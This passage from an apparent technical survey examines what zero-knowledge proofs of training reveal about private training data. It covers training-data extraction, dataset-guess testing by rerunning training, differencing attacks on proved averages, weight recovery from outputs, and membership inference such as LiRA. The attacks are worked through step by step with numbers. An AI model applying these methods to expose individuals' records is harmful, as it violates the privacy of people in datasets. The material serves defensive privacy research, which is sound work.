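In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues generated 600,000 pieces of text with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and picked out 1,800 that seemed suspiciously easy for it to predict. Of these, 604 were copies of training text, some with names, telephone numbers and addresses.

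With published weights, an attacker can calculate the probability that the model would produce a particular passage, without sampling. Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) did this in *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models*, giving models 50 tokens of a book and calculating the probability of the exact next 50. Llama 3.1 70B had a better than even chance of continuing word for word for passages covering about 42 percent of the first Harry Potter book. The models memorised much less of most books. Famous books probably appear many times in the training data, and repetition makes memorisation more likely, so a private document that appears once is at lower risk. That risk rises if a developer makes five passes over a small dataset, because the model then trains on every document five times.

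An attacker may also settle for text that resembles the training data. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025) compares a model's weights before and after fine-tuning and searches a public corpus for documents whose gradients point in the same direction as the change in weights. For a news classifier, training on the selected documents gave 80 percent accuracy, compared with 65 percent for random documents and 88 percent for the real data. *On Reconstructing Training Data From Bayesian Posteriors and Trained Models* (2025) counts such a result as a partial reconstruction. If an attack on a classifier of cats and dogs produces pictures of other cats and dogs, the attacker has still learned what kind of data the training set contains. A competitor might find that valuable, but it reveals little about any individual in the dataset.

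### What the proof adds for an attacker

The public statement and the knowledge that it is true can help an attacker, although the transcript doesn't. The statement often includes the initial weights, which the attack of Balle and colleagues needed and which most developers have no other reason to publish. An accepted proof also certifies that the weights are the exact output of the public training algorithm C on the committed data and randomness. Without a proof, an attacker could not be sure that the declared settings were accurate or that nobody had adjusted the weights afterwards.

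If the randomness is public too, the attacker can test a guess at the whole dataset by running C on it and comparing the result with the published weights. The guess is wrong if they differ and almost certainly right if they match, at least for the records that affected the result. A match doesn't confirm the features of a customer who never appeared in a batch.

The published weights then work like an unsalted hash of the dataset. Even if the lender used a hiding commitment for its records, an attacker who can rerun the training can test a guess at the dataset by comparing the resulting weights with the published ones. This test also helps resolve the ambiguity that Refael and colleagues describe, because training on a false solution to their equation would normally produce different weights.

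This test is realistic for a small model if the attacker knows nearly everything. Garg and colleagues report that training their logistic regression on 262,144 records took about 1 second in ordinary arithmetic and 11.5 seconds in the arithmetic of the proof. At the slower speed, an attacker could try all 11 possible values of a missing repayment code in about two minutes. Trying all 131,000 possible values of a missing bill amount would take 17 days on one machine. Someone who suspected that a developer had trained only on a particular leaked file could also use the test.

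An attacker has no realistic chance of guessing an unknown dataset from scratch. Checking even one good guess for the 7-billion-parameter model would cost $130,000 to $270,000, so few people would test many. But if the developer published the weights after each of the 477,000 training steps, an attacker could rerun a single step for less than a dollar and would have to guess only the contents of that batch.

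The test requires training to be exactly repeatable, as it is in most proof systems. The system of Garg and colleagues is an exception because it rounds numbers at random. For example, it would round 1.1 to 1 90 percent of the time and to 2 the other 10 percent. Even a rerun with the right data would therefore produce weights slightly different from the published ones, which could hide the effect of one customer among 262,144. The attacker could still reject guesses that were far off.

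Secret randomness stops the exact test if it affects the result and can't be guessed. A random 128-bit seed for the initial weights and batches is enough. The private sampling mode of Akgül and colleagues hides the batches this way. A guessable seed offers no protection, and Balle and colleagues note that hard-coded seeds are one way an attacker can learn the initial weights.

A regulator that chooses the seed can run the test itself. The two parties can avoid this by choosing the seed together. The lender commits to a secret random number, the regulator replies with one of its own, and the lender proves that it trained with a seed computed from both. The lender then can't pick a favourable seed, and the regulator doesn't know the seed.

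Some models don't depend on the seed. If a lender published the trees from ZKBoost's deterministic training, anyone who knew the settings could check a guess at its customers' records. The same is true of a convex model trained to its optimum. If the lender proves only that its model is close to the optimum, as Tan and colleagues propose, the proof gives an attacker a much weaker check. For example, if the proof shows that the average gradient over 30,000 customers has a length of at most 0.0005, the sum of the gradients could be as long as 15, while a single customer's gradient might have a length of about 1. An attacker who knew every other customer's record could not rely on that bound to calculate the missing one.

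Keeping the seeds secret also doesn't stop attacks that don't rerun the training, such as extracting memorised text or testing statistically whether a model was trained on a particular record. Limiting those attacks requires adding noise during training. In *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*, Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle cite evidence that preventing reconstruction requires less noise than hiding whether a record was used.

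## What proved results about a hidden model reveal

Keeping the weights secret prevents attacks that use published weights, but a regulator usually wants to know more than how the lender trained its model. It may ask for the model's accuracy, its score for one applicant, the difference in error rates between two groups, or whether a particular record was in the training data. The lender can answer each question and prove that the answer is correct for the committed model and data.

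The answer then belongs to the public statement. For a question F with answer v, the zero-knowledge condition is

Sim(c_D, c_M, F, v) ≈ π, where v = F(data, model).

The simulator receives v, so zero knowledge doesn't limit what v reveals, just as it doesn't limit what published weights reveal. It also doesn't limit what someone could learn by combining the answers to 100 questions.

### Audits with ZKAudit

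*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes ZKAudit, a system for answering such questions about deep networks. The developer publishes a separate commitment to each training record, which reveals the exact number of records. The developer uses public randomness to set the order of training, proves every gradient step and publishes a commitment to the final weights.

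Afterwards, a user can propose any audit function of the data and weights. If the developer agrees, it publishes the output with a proof that anyone can check. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues say that the verifier learns nothing about the data and weights "aside from the output of the audit function". They note that a developer may refuse a function that returns the training data.

They tested the audits on a recommender system trained on film ratings and on a dataset of 1,020 flower photographs:

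| Audit | What the output reveals | Computing cost |
|---|---|---:|
| Censorship, to within 5 percentage points | Roughly where one item ranks for one user | $0.42 |
| Censorship, to within 1 percentage point | The same rank, more precisely | $10.59 |
| Counterfactual | How recommendations change after a changed training run | $8,456 |
| Copyright | Whether training images resemble a rights holder's image | $108 |
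| Demographic disparity | Summary statistics of the training data | $108 |

The censorship audit takes little computation because it needs only predictions for a random sample of items. With 600 samples, the standard bound gives an error of at most 5 percentage points with 90 percent confidence. The counterfactual audit takes far more computation because the developer has to prove two training runs. The test of this audit used flower data, which has no demographics, so it measured only the computation required.

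Low prices make it practical to ask many questions. For $420, someone could learn the approximate ranks of 1,000 films for one user. The recommender learned these preferences from that user's ratings, so the list would reveal a good deal about those ratings.

### A loss on texts chosen after the commitment

*zkLLMPoT* proves results about language models without proving how the developer trained them. The auditor first fixes what to measure and which values it will accept. The developer then commits to the weights, and the auditor chooses the test texts only after that. If the developer knew the texts earlier, it could train the model on them and get a good result that was a poor guide to the model's performance on other texts. Finally, the developer proves the committed model's loss on the chosen texts. The loss is the sum of −log p over the predicted tokens, where p is the probability the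 model gave to the actual next token.

The auditor can also choose a single passage and learn the model's loss on it. Models tend to have a low loss on text they have memorised, so *zkLLMPoT* offers this as a membership check. The proof hides the weights and all intermediate values, but it is designed to reveal a sign of membership. It proves that the loss is correct, but not that the passage was in the training data. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that nobody can establish how often such a test gives false alarms, because that would require versions of the model trained without the text.

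The developer commits to the weights only once, which takes about two to three and a half minutes for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Each 512-token passage then takes 41 to 59 seconds to prove, so a single GPU could prove about 1,500 to 2,100 membership checks a day. These times are sums of separate benchmarks for the main operations, and a complete system could be slower.

### An exact value or a range

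In *zkLLMPoT*, the auditor accepts if the loss v lies in a range that was public from the start, but it also learns v itself, which it doesn't need for a pass-or-fail decision. Suppose a developer says it has adapted a model to biomedical text, and the auditor requires a loss of at most 1.10 per token. A proof that the loss meets this limit would be enough. Disclosing that the loss is 0.99 would also reveal to competitors how good the model is.

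A *range proof* shows that a committed number lies in a public interval without revealing the number. *SilentLedger* (2025), a system for auditing blockchains, uses range proofs for Pedersen commitments, which the *zkLLMPoT* prototype also uses. The developer already commits to v during the protocol, so it could give a range proof instead of disclosing v, with little extra overhead. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* takes this approach. Its prover shows that the metric is at most τ, a public threshold included in the statement.

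A loss between 0 and 16 with 16 binary places has about a million possible values, so an exact answer can reveal 20 bits of information, while a pass-or-fail answer reveals at most one. But an auditor who can keep choosing new thresholds can find the exact value in 20 answers by asking whether the loss is below 8, then below 4 or 12, and so on. A refusal can reveal as much as an answer if the developer refuses only when it would fail. The two parties should therefore agree on the passing range before either knows the result, and test it only once.

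### Subtracting one average from another

An average over many records seems harmless, but two averages can expose a single record. Suppose the lender proves that its model has a mean loss of 0.5000 on 1,000 committed records. Another auditor asks for the mean on the same records except one, and the lender proves that it is 0.4990. Multiplying each mean by the number of records gives the totals, and their difference is the missing record's loss:

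1,000 × 0.5000 − 999 × 0.4990 = 500.000 − 498.501 = 1.499.

This works because the model is the same both times. If the lender had retrained without the record, the losses on the other 999 records would have changed too.

The loss can reveal whether the customer defaulted. For a model that predicts default, the loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to what happened. A loss of 1.499 means p was about 0.223. If the lender has also disclosed that it gave this customer a 22.3 percent chance of default, the customer must have defaulted, because repayment would have produced a loss of only 0.253.

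Rounding makes the result less precise. If both means are rounded to four decimal places, the customer's loss could be anywhere from about 1.40 to 1.60, which is still precise enough to identify the default. With two decimal places, both means would be 0.50 and the subtraction would be useless. A proof that each mean is below 0.6 would protect the customer even better.

A minimum group size doesn't prevent the attack, since both groups here are large. If the lender refuses to answer about groups that differ by only a few records, an attacker can spread the difference over several questions. Each exact mean gives a linear equation in the individual losses, so 1,000 independent questions about subsets of the 1,000 records determine every loss. Limiting the number of questions per auditor doesn't help either if the answers are public, as they are in ZKAudit, because auditors can combine them.

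Statistics about the data alone have the same weakness, even if the lender retrains. If the lender proves that 6,600 customers in its dataset defaulted, deletes one customer's record on request, and then proves that the number is 6,599, anyone who knows whose record it deleted learns that this person defaulted.

### Recovering a model from its outputs

Proved predictions can reveal the model itself. A linear model with d weights and a bias has d + 1 unknown numbers, and each exact output gives one equation. With two features, the model is

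output = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b.

If the lender proves outputs of 3, 5 and 2 for the inputs (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), then b = 3, w₁ = 2 and w₂ = −1. The inputs have to give independent equations, so three points on one line would not be enough. For a model with 23 features, 24 suitable inputs are enough.

Logistic regression is almost as easy to recover, because an attacker can convert each probability back into the score that produced it. Garg and colleagues replace the logistic curve with straight segments, which makes this slightly harder. An output of 0.7 means a score of exactly 0.2, but any score of 0.5 or more gives an output of 1, so the attacker needs inputs whose scores fall on the middle segment.

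The proofs help the attacker by guaranteeing that every equation describes the same weights. Without them, the lender could have updated the model between questions or altered some of the answers. Once the attacker has the weights, it can use the attacks on published weights, including one that recovers a missing record from a convex model if the attacker knows all the others.

Researchers have extracted larger models too. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) begins its history of this work with Tramèr and colleagues, who in 2016 copied linear models, decision trees and small neural networks with a moderate number of queries. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues recovered part of the weights of production language models.

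A language model's last layer multiplies a vector of perhaps 2,048 numbers by a fixed matrix to produce a score for every token in a vocabulary of tens of thousands. All the score vectors therefore lie in a space of only 2,048 dimensions. An attacker who collects more than 2,048 of these vectors can find the number of dimensions, which is the model's width, and can recover the matrix up to an unknown change of coordinates, but the earlier layers remain hidden.

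The risk depends on how much each proof discloses. *zkLLMPoT* takes 53 seconds per proof for a model with 1.1 billion parameters. At that rate, an attacker could collect 2,050 complete score vectors in about 30 hours if each proof disclosed one. But *zkLLMPoT* discloses only a single loss per proof, which at best gives the log-probability of one token. The attacker would therefore need about 2,050 tokens in each of 2,050 contexts, or 4.2 million proofs, which would take seven years. Shorter texts and more GPUs would reduce the time, but the attack would still take a lot of computation.

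Commercial services already restrict their outputs in a similar way. According to *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026), they typically return at most 20 token probabilities. *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-$K$ Censored API Access* (2026) studies extraction under such limits. An attacker may not need the weights. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, 2025) covers attacks that copy a model's behaviour by training another model on its answers. These attacks need many answers, which an ordinary service without proofs supplies much faster than one with proofs.

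### Proofs of exact answers and added noise

A common defence against membership attacks is to change the model's answers slightly. MemGuard, which Sun and colleagues cite, adds noise to a classifier's confidence scores. A lender can't use this defence if it must prove the model's exact output. If the committed model's score is 0.48 and the lender reports 0.51, it can't prove that the model produced 0.51.

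The lender can still use noise if the noise is part of the function it proves:

answer = model(x) + noise(k, x),

where k is a secret key to which the lender commits in advance. The proof then covers both terms. The commitment is necessary because a lender free to pick any noise within ±0.05 could steer individual decisions. It could raise an applicant's default score from 0.48 to 0.53 and so reject someone whom the model would have accepted at a cut-off of 0.5. The lender and the regulator should choose k together, as they would a training seed, without the regulator learning it, because it could then subtract the noise.

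If the noise depends on x, a repeated question gets the same answer. With fresh noise each time, an attacker could ask 400 times and average the answers, which would reduce a typical error of 0.05 to 0.0025. But the attacker can still change the applicant's income by a dollar and get new noise on almost the same score. Noise therefore needs a limit on total disclosure, such as the privacy budget in differential privacy.

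A regulator also has to decide which function to check. If the fairness proof covers the model without noise but applicants receive scores with added noise, the regulator has checked a different rule from the one that decides their applications.

Alternatively, the lender can prove only a rounded score, or only whether the model accepts the applicant. This needs no secret key, and the lender can't manipulate it. It also slows down extraction, though not by much for a linear model. An attacker can vary one feature until the decision changes, which takes about 17 proofs if the feature has 131,000 possible values. The score at that point almost equals the cut-off, which gives the attacker one equation. For 23 features, 23 such points determine the weights and the cut-off up to a common factor, which doesn't affect any decision. The attacker needs about 400 proofs in total, instead of 24.

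### Proving that a record was or was not in the data

The owner of a record may want a definite answer about whether a developer trained on it. In the first version of *zkDL*, Sun and colleagues let the developer prove either answer with a variant of the Merkle tree. Each bit of a record's hash determines whether the path to its place in the tree goes left or right. The developer proves that a record is present as in an ordinary Merkle tree, and proves that it is absent by showing an empty node on the path where the record would have been.

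Building the tree for the CIFAR-10 image dataset took 3 to 10 minutes, depending on the hash function. Checking each of 1,000 absent records then took about 0.05 milliseconds. The answers were always correct, whereas the statistical attacks that Sun and colleagues cite reached at most 63.7 percent accuracy on the same dataset.

Like Sharma's matching, these proofs detect only exact copies, so changing one pixel of an image evades them. The copyright audit in ZKAudit addresses this by comparing image features. It should return only whether any training image is too similar, because exact distances could reveal the features. If each image has d features, a training image's distances from d + 1 suitable known points are enough to calculate its features.

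An exclusion proof also depends on when the developer committed to the dataset. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) proposes that a model owner refute a membership claim by presenting a dataset that lacks the record and could plausibly have produced the model. The owner can do this in zero knowledge. But that dataset may not be the one used in training, so a regulator who wants to know which data the developer used needs a commitment made before training and a proof that the developer trained the model on the committed dataset.

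A server that deletes a record on request could later add it back. In *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues, 2022), the server proves every update to the model and uses chains of hashes to show that a deleted record has not been added back. The server could still add the same data under a new identifier. The paper leaves this case out of scope because another user might honestly have submitted identical data.

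Even a single exclusion proof can reveal information about other records. In a small example from Sun and colleagues, the three training records have the hashes 000, 010 and 011. To show that a record with hash 101 is absent, the developer reveals that the whole branch of hashes beginning with 1 is empty, which also rules out every other record in that branch.

In a large dataset each empty branch covers far less, but its depth reveals the approximate number of records. With 50,000 records, the proof for a random absent record ends at an average depth of about 17. This average grows by one each time the dataset doubles, so averaging the depth over 100 proofs would typically give the size to within about 15 percent.

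The proof also contains the value of the branch next to the empty one, and that neighboring branch usually holds only one record. Sun and colleagues use commitments without randomness here, so anyone who receives the proof can test guesses about that record. The zero-knowledge sets that Sharma uses for the bank's records avoid both leaks because their proofs reveal nothing about the size of the set or its other entries.

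No proof system can hide the answers it proves, and a series of answers can reveal more than whether a particular record was in the training data. Someone who knows all of a customer's record except one repayment code can ask about each of the 11 possible versions and learn the correct code. Someone with a list of 100,000 complete records could find every one that was in the training data. If the dataset contained only patients with a particular disease, each match would disclose a diagnosis.

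The developer can limit this by answering only people who show that the record is theirs, for example with a signature from the bank or hospital that issued it. A customer who asks about their own record then learns one fact about themselves, and nobody can try all 11 codes for someone else. This restriction isn't practical for every copyright claim, because many people may hold copies of the same photograph and few can prove they own it.

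## Membership inference against models with a proof of training

A developer can choose to prove whether a record was in its committed dataset. *Membership inference* doesn't need the developer's agreement. Someone who has a record and can query the model, or has its weights, looks for signs that the model was trained on that record and makes a statistical guess. An attacker might use membership inference to learn something private about a person, and a rights holder might use it to support a claim that a developer took data without permission.

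### The membership game

Researchers measure membership inference attacks with a game. A challenger tosses a coin to decide whether to include a particular customer's record in the training set, trains the model, and gives the attacker the model or access to its outputs. The attacker knows the record and has to guess whether it was included. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) uses a close variant, in which the challenger trains the model first and then shows the attacker either a record from the training set or a fresh one from the same population. In both versions, an attacker who guesses at random is right half the time.

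Average accuracy is a poor measure of how dangerous an attack is. Suppose one attack identifies 0.1 percent of customers with certainty and guesses about everyone else, while another is right 50.05 percent of the time about any customer. Both are 50.05 percent accurate, but the first exposes some customers completely, while the second is practically useless.

Real attacks have the same problem. A model usually has a lower loss on records it trained on, so the simplest attack flags every record whose loss is below a threshold. Carlini and colleagues tried this on a classifier for the CIFAR-10 photographs, and the attack was about 60 percent accurate. But of the 1 percent of images with the lowest losses, which the attack ranks as most likely to be training images, only 48 percent were. The attack was reliable only for the images with the highest losses, none of which had been in the training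 set.

They therefore recommend reporting the *true-positive rate* (the share of training records that the attack flags) at a very low *false-positive rate* (the share of other records that it flags). At a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, random flagging would catch 0.1 percent of the training records, but the simple loss attack caught none.

### The likelihood-ratio attack

A single loss threshold works badly because some records are easy to predict whether or not the model trained on them. The likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), which Carlini and colleagues introduced, allows for this by checking how other models do on the same record:

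1. The attacker collects data from the same population as the training data and draws many random training sets from it.
2. It trains a *reference model*, also known as a shadow model, on each set, with the record in question included in half of the sets.
3. It asks every reference model for p, the probability the model gives to the record's true label, and converts p into a score, φ = log(p/(1 − p)).
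4. It fits one normal distribution to the scores of the models trained with the record and another to the scores of those trained without it.
5. It computes the target model's score and divides its likelihood under the first distribution by its likelihood under the second.

The loss is −log p, so the score contains the same information. The conversion is useful because the distribution of the scores, unlike that of the losses, is fairly close to normal.

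Suppose the attacker wants to know whether a lender's model trained on a customer who defaulted despite a high income. The reference models trained with this record have an average score of 3, those trained without it have an average of 1, and both groups have a standard deviation of 1. The lender's model gives the default a probability of 0.97, which is a loss of 0.03 and a score of 3.48. The likelihood ratio is

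exp(−(3.48 − 3)²/2) / exp(−(3.48 − 1)²/2) ≈ 19.

The score is 19 times as likely if the model trained on the customer's record as if it did not, but about 0.7 percent of models trained without the record would score at least this high. An attacker who accepted only a 0.1 percent false-positive rate would need a score of 4.09, or a probability of 98.4 percent. About 14 percent of models trained with the record would reach that score.

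For a typical customer who repaid on time, the average scores might be 4.5 with the record and 4.4 without it. The same probability of 0.97 would then give a ratio of about 0.9, from which the attacker would learn almost nothing. Unusual records are more exposed. Carlini and colleagues added images with random labels to a training set and found them much easier to detect than ordinary images.

The attacker can also train all its reference models before it knows which record it will test. None of these models is trained on that record, and the attacker checks whether the target model's score on it is unusually high. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, this version found at most 20 percent fewer members than the full attack with the same number of models.

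### Results on image models

In the original tests, LiRA used 256 reference models, each of which took about six minutes to train. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, it found 8.4 percent of the training images for CIFAR-10 and 27.6 percent for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The best earlier attacks found 2.2 and 7.4 percent. The average accuracies on CIFAR-10 were much closer, at 63.8 percent for LiRA and 60.3 percent for the best earlier attack.

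LiRA is still the usual standard of comparison, according to *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026). Newer attacks improve on it in particular settings. *Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios* (2026) reports a true-positive rate more than 25 percent higher than that of strong baselines when false positives must be rare.

Some of LiRA's success came from the models it attacked, which were far more confident about their training images than about new ones. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues (2026) repeated the attack on models trained with standard methods against overfitting, such as varying the images more during training. On CIFAR-10, the true-positive rate at 0.1 percent false positives fell from 10.3 to 2.7 percent, and to 0.5 percent when the developer also started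 from a network trained on other images. The classifier's accuracy rose from 93.6 to 97.0 percent with the defences.

Even a low false-positive rate can lead to many wrong accusations if few of the candidates are members. Suppose an attacker tests 10,000 people, 100 of whom were in the training data, with a true-positive rate of 2.7 percent and a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent. The attack would flag about 3 members and 10 non-members. A stricter threshold would help, but the attacker has to estimate it from their own reference models. When Jebreel and colleagues aimed for a false-positive rate of 0.001 percent against the better-trained CIFAR-10 models, they got 0.033 percent on average. When 1 percent of the candidates were members, only about two thirds of the flagged images had been in the training set.

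An attacker with the weights can infer membership without reference models. *ImpMIA* (Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues, 2025) uses the same property of long-trained networks as the reconstruction attacks on published weights, which is that the weights are approximately a weighted sum of gradients from the training records. Instead of reconstructing the records, ImpMIA starts with a pool of candidates and estimates how much each one contributes to the sum. Candidates with large contributions are probably members. The attack assumes that the pool contains all or a good part of the training set. On CIFAR-10, without knowing how the developer trained the model, it found 2.8 percent of members at a false-positive rate of 0.01 percent, compared with 0.55 percent for LiRA under the same conditions.

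### Language models and flawed test sets

Documents in a language model's pretraining data are harder to detect. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) gives two reasons. The model sees each document only a few times among a huge number of others. Much of the text is also repeated or nearly repeated, so a document outside the training set may overlap heavily with documents inside it.

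Several early studies nevertheless reported an *AUC* of around 0.8. The AUC is the probability that an attack gives a random member a higher score than a random non-member, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. These studies took their members from before the model's training cutoff and their non-members from after it. One popular test set, WikiMIA, compares Wikipedia text from before 2017 with text from after 2023. An attack can separate the two by topic or vocabulary without detecting any trace of training. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* that simple classifiers with no access to the model have beaten the published attacks on several such test sets.

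Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, built a fairer test from the public training data of OLMo 2, a family of open language models. They matched members and non-members on vocabulary and, where possible, on date and quality. A classifier that saw only the words then scored 0.50, no better than chance. Two of the 18 attacks tied for the best average score, 0.68. One of them compares the model's loss on a text with how well a standard program can compress the text. When Shi and colleagues deliberately mismatched the two groups, the AUC of some attacks changed by as much as 0.42.

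Most of these attacks avoid training reference models because that takes a lot of compute, so their poor results might only show that the attacks are weak. To test this, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained over 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters and attacked them with LiRA. When models were trained for one pass on 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for choosing the size of a training set, the AUC stayed below 0.7 and was 0.55 for the largest model. It reached 0.75 for a model with 140 million parameters trained on only about 1 million documents, a seventh of the amount under that rule. More passes also made the attack stronger. For a model of the same size, the AUC rose from 0.57 after the first pass to 0.80 after the tenth.

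Detecting a document is also different from extracting it. Of the 1,000 documents that LiRA flagged most strongly, 713 were members. Extracting even the easiest of these with 90 percent confidence would have taken about 230,000 attempts.

Banaei and colleagues came closer to a real training run. They repeated the final 50-billion-token stage of pretraining for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, using the official data order. For each of 7,814 pairs of similar documents, they tossed a coin to decide which one to insert into the training data. The official model had trained on the same data without the inserted documents, so it was a nearly ideal reference.

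Comparing the two models' losses gave an AUC of 0.77 for documents inserted once, but at a false-positive rate of 1 percent it found only 3.8 percent of the inserted documents. A refined version with separate thresholds for each type of document found 31.4 percent. Attacks without a reference model had AUCs within 0.07 of 0.5. Repetition made papers much easier to detect, and the attack found most of those inserted between four and eight times.

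*Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) notes that fine-tuned models are more vulnerable to membership inference than pretrained ones, although training only small added matrices with LoRA may reduce memorisation. The weak results of attacks on pretraining data therefore offer little reassurance to a hospital that fine-tunes a public model on its own patient letters.

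### Why a proof doesn't stop the attack

A zkPoT does not make these attacks harder. They use only the model or its outputs, and an honest developer releases the same model with or without a proof. The attacker also receives the commitments and the proof but can ignore them.

The proof messages don't help the attacker, since a simulator could have imitated them without the training data. Any advantage must come from the public statement and the knowledge that it is true.

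If a developer publishes a proof but gives nobody access to the model, an attacker has nothing to query. This protection comes from withholding the model, and it weakens as soon as the developer answers queries or proves the model's loss on a text the attacker chose.

### How much the disclosed recipe helps

LiRA works best when the reference models resemble the target, and the attacker can usually learn how to build them from the public statement. It gives the architecture, the optimiser, the number of steps and other settings. It should also specify how the developer varied the images during training, since this is part of the training algorithm. Carlini and colleagues tested reference models trained with the wrong settings and found that a wrong guess about these variations weakened the attack most, while the choice of optimiser hardly mattered. Reference models with a related architecture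 also worked well. Attacking one residual network with reference models of a different depth reduced the true-positive rate only from 5 to 4 percent.

Larger mismatches can weaken an attack more. In *Hyperparameters in Score-Based Membership Inference Attacks*, Pradhan, Tobaben and colleagues (2025) attacked image classifiers that a developer had fine-tuned from public networks. When the attacker assumed the wrong architecture, the true-positive rate at 0.1 percent false positives fell by about 93 percent. This drop was much greater than in the tests of Carlini and colleagues, probably because the two architectures used, a residual network and a vision transformer, are built very differently. *Is Difficulty Calibration All We Need?* (2024) also found that its attack worked best with identical architectures. In *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (2025), which studies networks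 for graph data, every attack got weaker when the architecture, optimiser and share of data all differed from the target's.

Pradhan and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew the architecture but not the batch size or learning rate. When the attacker chose the settings that gave its reference models the best accuracy, its true-positive rate was a quarter of that achieved by an attacker who knew the real settings. It did almost as well as that attacker when it instead chose the settings that made its reference models' losses most similar to the target's. They conclude that hiding these settings doesn't improve privacy.

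Hiding the training settings forces the attacker to train more models. With 128 reference models, 16 candidate settings and 20 trials to find each candidate, their formula gives 447 models to train instead of 128. Disclosing the settings in a public statement would save the attacker about 70 percent of the training runs. For classifiers that train in minutes, the extra runs hardly matter.

Golbari and colleagues compared the value of the training settings with that of other information. They removed what LiRA normally assumes, one item at a time, in attacks on classifiers for CINIC-10, a larger dataset in the style of CIFAR-10:

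| What the attacker lacks | Members found at 0.01% false positives |
|---|---:|
| Nothing | 7.59% |
| The training settings | 5.81% |
| The share of candidates that are members | 5.70% |
| Candidates drawn only from the training population | 3.73% |
| All three | 2.27% |

Giving the attacker the training settings, as a public statement does, raised the number of members found by about 30 percent. Giving the attacker the right kind of data doubled the number, but a zkPoT keeps the training data secret. *Membership Inference Attacks for Unseen Classes* (2025) shows that attacks with reference models often did worse than a simple loss threshold when the attacker had no examples of the class being tested. A competitor who knows a lender's exact training settings but has no similar customer records would have a comparable problem.

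Knowing the random seed seems to help an attacker little. In the OLMo 2 experiment, a reference model trained with a different seed kept 92 percent of the same-seed model's advantage over guessing. Knowing the starting weights may be more useful. A proof of fine-tuning often includes their hash, and an attacker who recognises it can use the original model as a reference without training one.

The recipe for a large model is of limited use to an attacker who can't afford to follow it. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) describes LiRA's 32 to 256 reference models as unaffordable in most realistic situations. Training 128 copies of the 7-billion-parameter model in the earlier example would cost $17 million to $35 million, at $130,000 to $270,000 per run. But one reference model can be enough for a weaker attack, and repeating the last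 stage of OLMo 2's pretraining would cost only about $1,000 at the same price per operation.

All these figures are indirect evidence about the effect of a zkPoT, because Carlini and colleagues, Pradhan and colleagues, and Golbari and colleagues attacked models without proofs. A direct test would be to attack the same model twice, once using the contents of its public statement and once without them.

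### Membership inference as evidence

The same test can help people whose data a developer used. Suppose a newspaper finds that a language model has a very low loss on one of its articles and accuses the developer of training on it. A court would want to know how often a model that had not trained on the article would have a loss this low, because the developer's model might have learned the same facts and phrases from other reports of the event.

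Zhang, Das and colleagues argue that bounding this false-positive rate requires a model trained on the same data without the article. Losses on other articles can't replace it, because those articles may be harder or easier to predict. Sharma uses this argument to reject membership inference as evidence for a bank whose records were stolen, since an auditor who doesn't know the rest of the training data can't train such a model. Sharma thinks combining the scores of many records has the same weakness.

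The OLMo 2 results justify the concern. Inserting scientific papers into the training data also improved the model's predictions of similar papers that had not been inserted. This general improvement was almost twice as large as the extra improvement from training on a particular paper. An auditor who saw only that the model had improved on a paper could easily accuse the developer of training on it when the developer had used only similar papers.

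One reply is to arrange the comparison before publication. The newspaper could write two equally good versions of a passage, toss a coin, publish one and keep the other secret. If the model never trained on either version, or on copies of the published one, it is equally likely to score either one higher. With ten such passages, the chance that it would score the published version higher every time is 1 in 1,024. This bounds the false-positive rate without retraining, but it can't help with articles the newspaper has already published.

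The method also needs several documents. Banaei and colleagues needed 13 matched pairs with the nearly ideal reference model for an 80 percent chance of detecting training at a 5 percent false-positive rate. They needed 14 with a reference trained from another seed and 87 with the model from before the final training stage. A newspaper or bank could supply that many, but a single patient usually could not.

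Another reply is to train the missing model, the one without the article. An outsider can do this for an open model such as OLMo 2. If the model is closed, the developer would have to do it, and a zkPoT could show that the two runs used the same algorithm and that their datasets differed only in that article. The comparison would still need several runs, because one model doesn't show how much the loss varies from run to run. A developer willing to do all this could more easily use its commitment to the dataset to prove whether the article was included.

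Membership inference is more useful in cases that such an exact proof doesn't cover. A developer that changes a few words in each article can truthfully prove that the originals weren't in its dataset, but the model may still have a suspiciously low loss on them. A proof of fine-tuning also doesn't cover the data behind the starting weights. In these cases a regulator could treat a high score as a reason to investigate, which requires less certainty than a verdict. Jebreel and colleagues likewise think that unreliable scores weaken claims about individual records but can still show where to look further. The regulator could then ask the developer for a proof that checks the training data for close matches to the article, or for the history of the starting weights.

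## How zero knowledge differs from differential privacy

A membership inference attack works on the model itself, so a better proof can't stop it. *Differential privacy* (DP) can limit the attack because it restricts how much the released model may depend on any one record. Zero knowledge and DP both require two probability distributions to be close, but they compare different distributions and measure closeness differently.

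### The definition of differential privacy

Suppose a lender trains a model on 30,000 customers, including one named Anna, and could also have trained it on the other 29,999. The training uses random noise, so each dataset leads to a range of possible models. Differential privacy requires every outcome to be almost as likely without Anna's record as with it. Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, define a randomised algorithm K as ε-differentially private if

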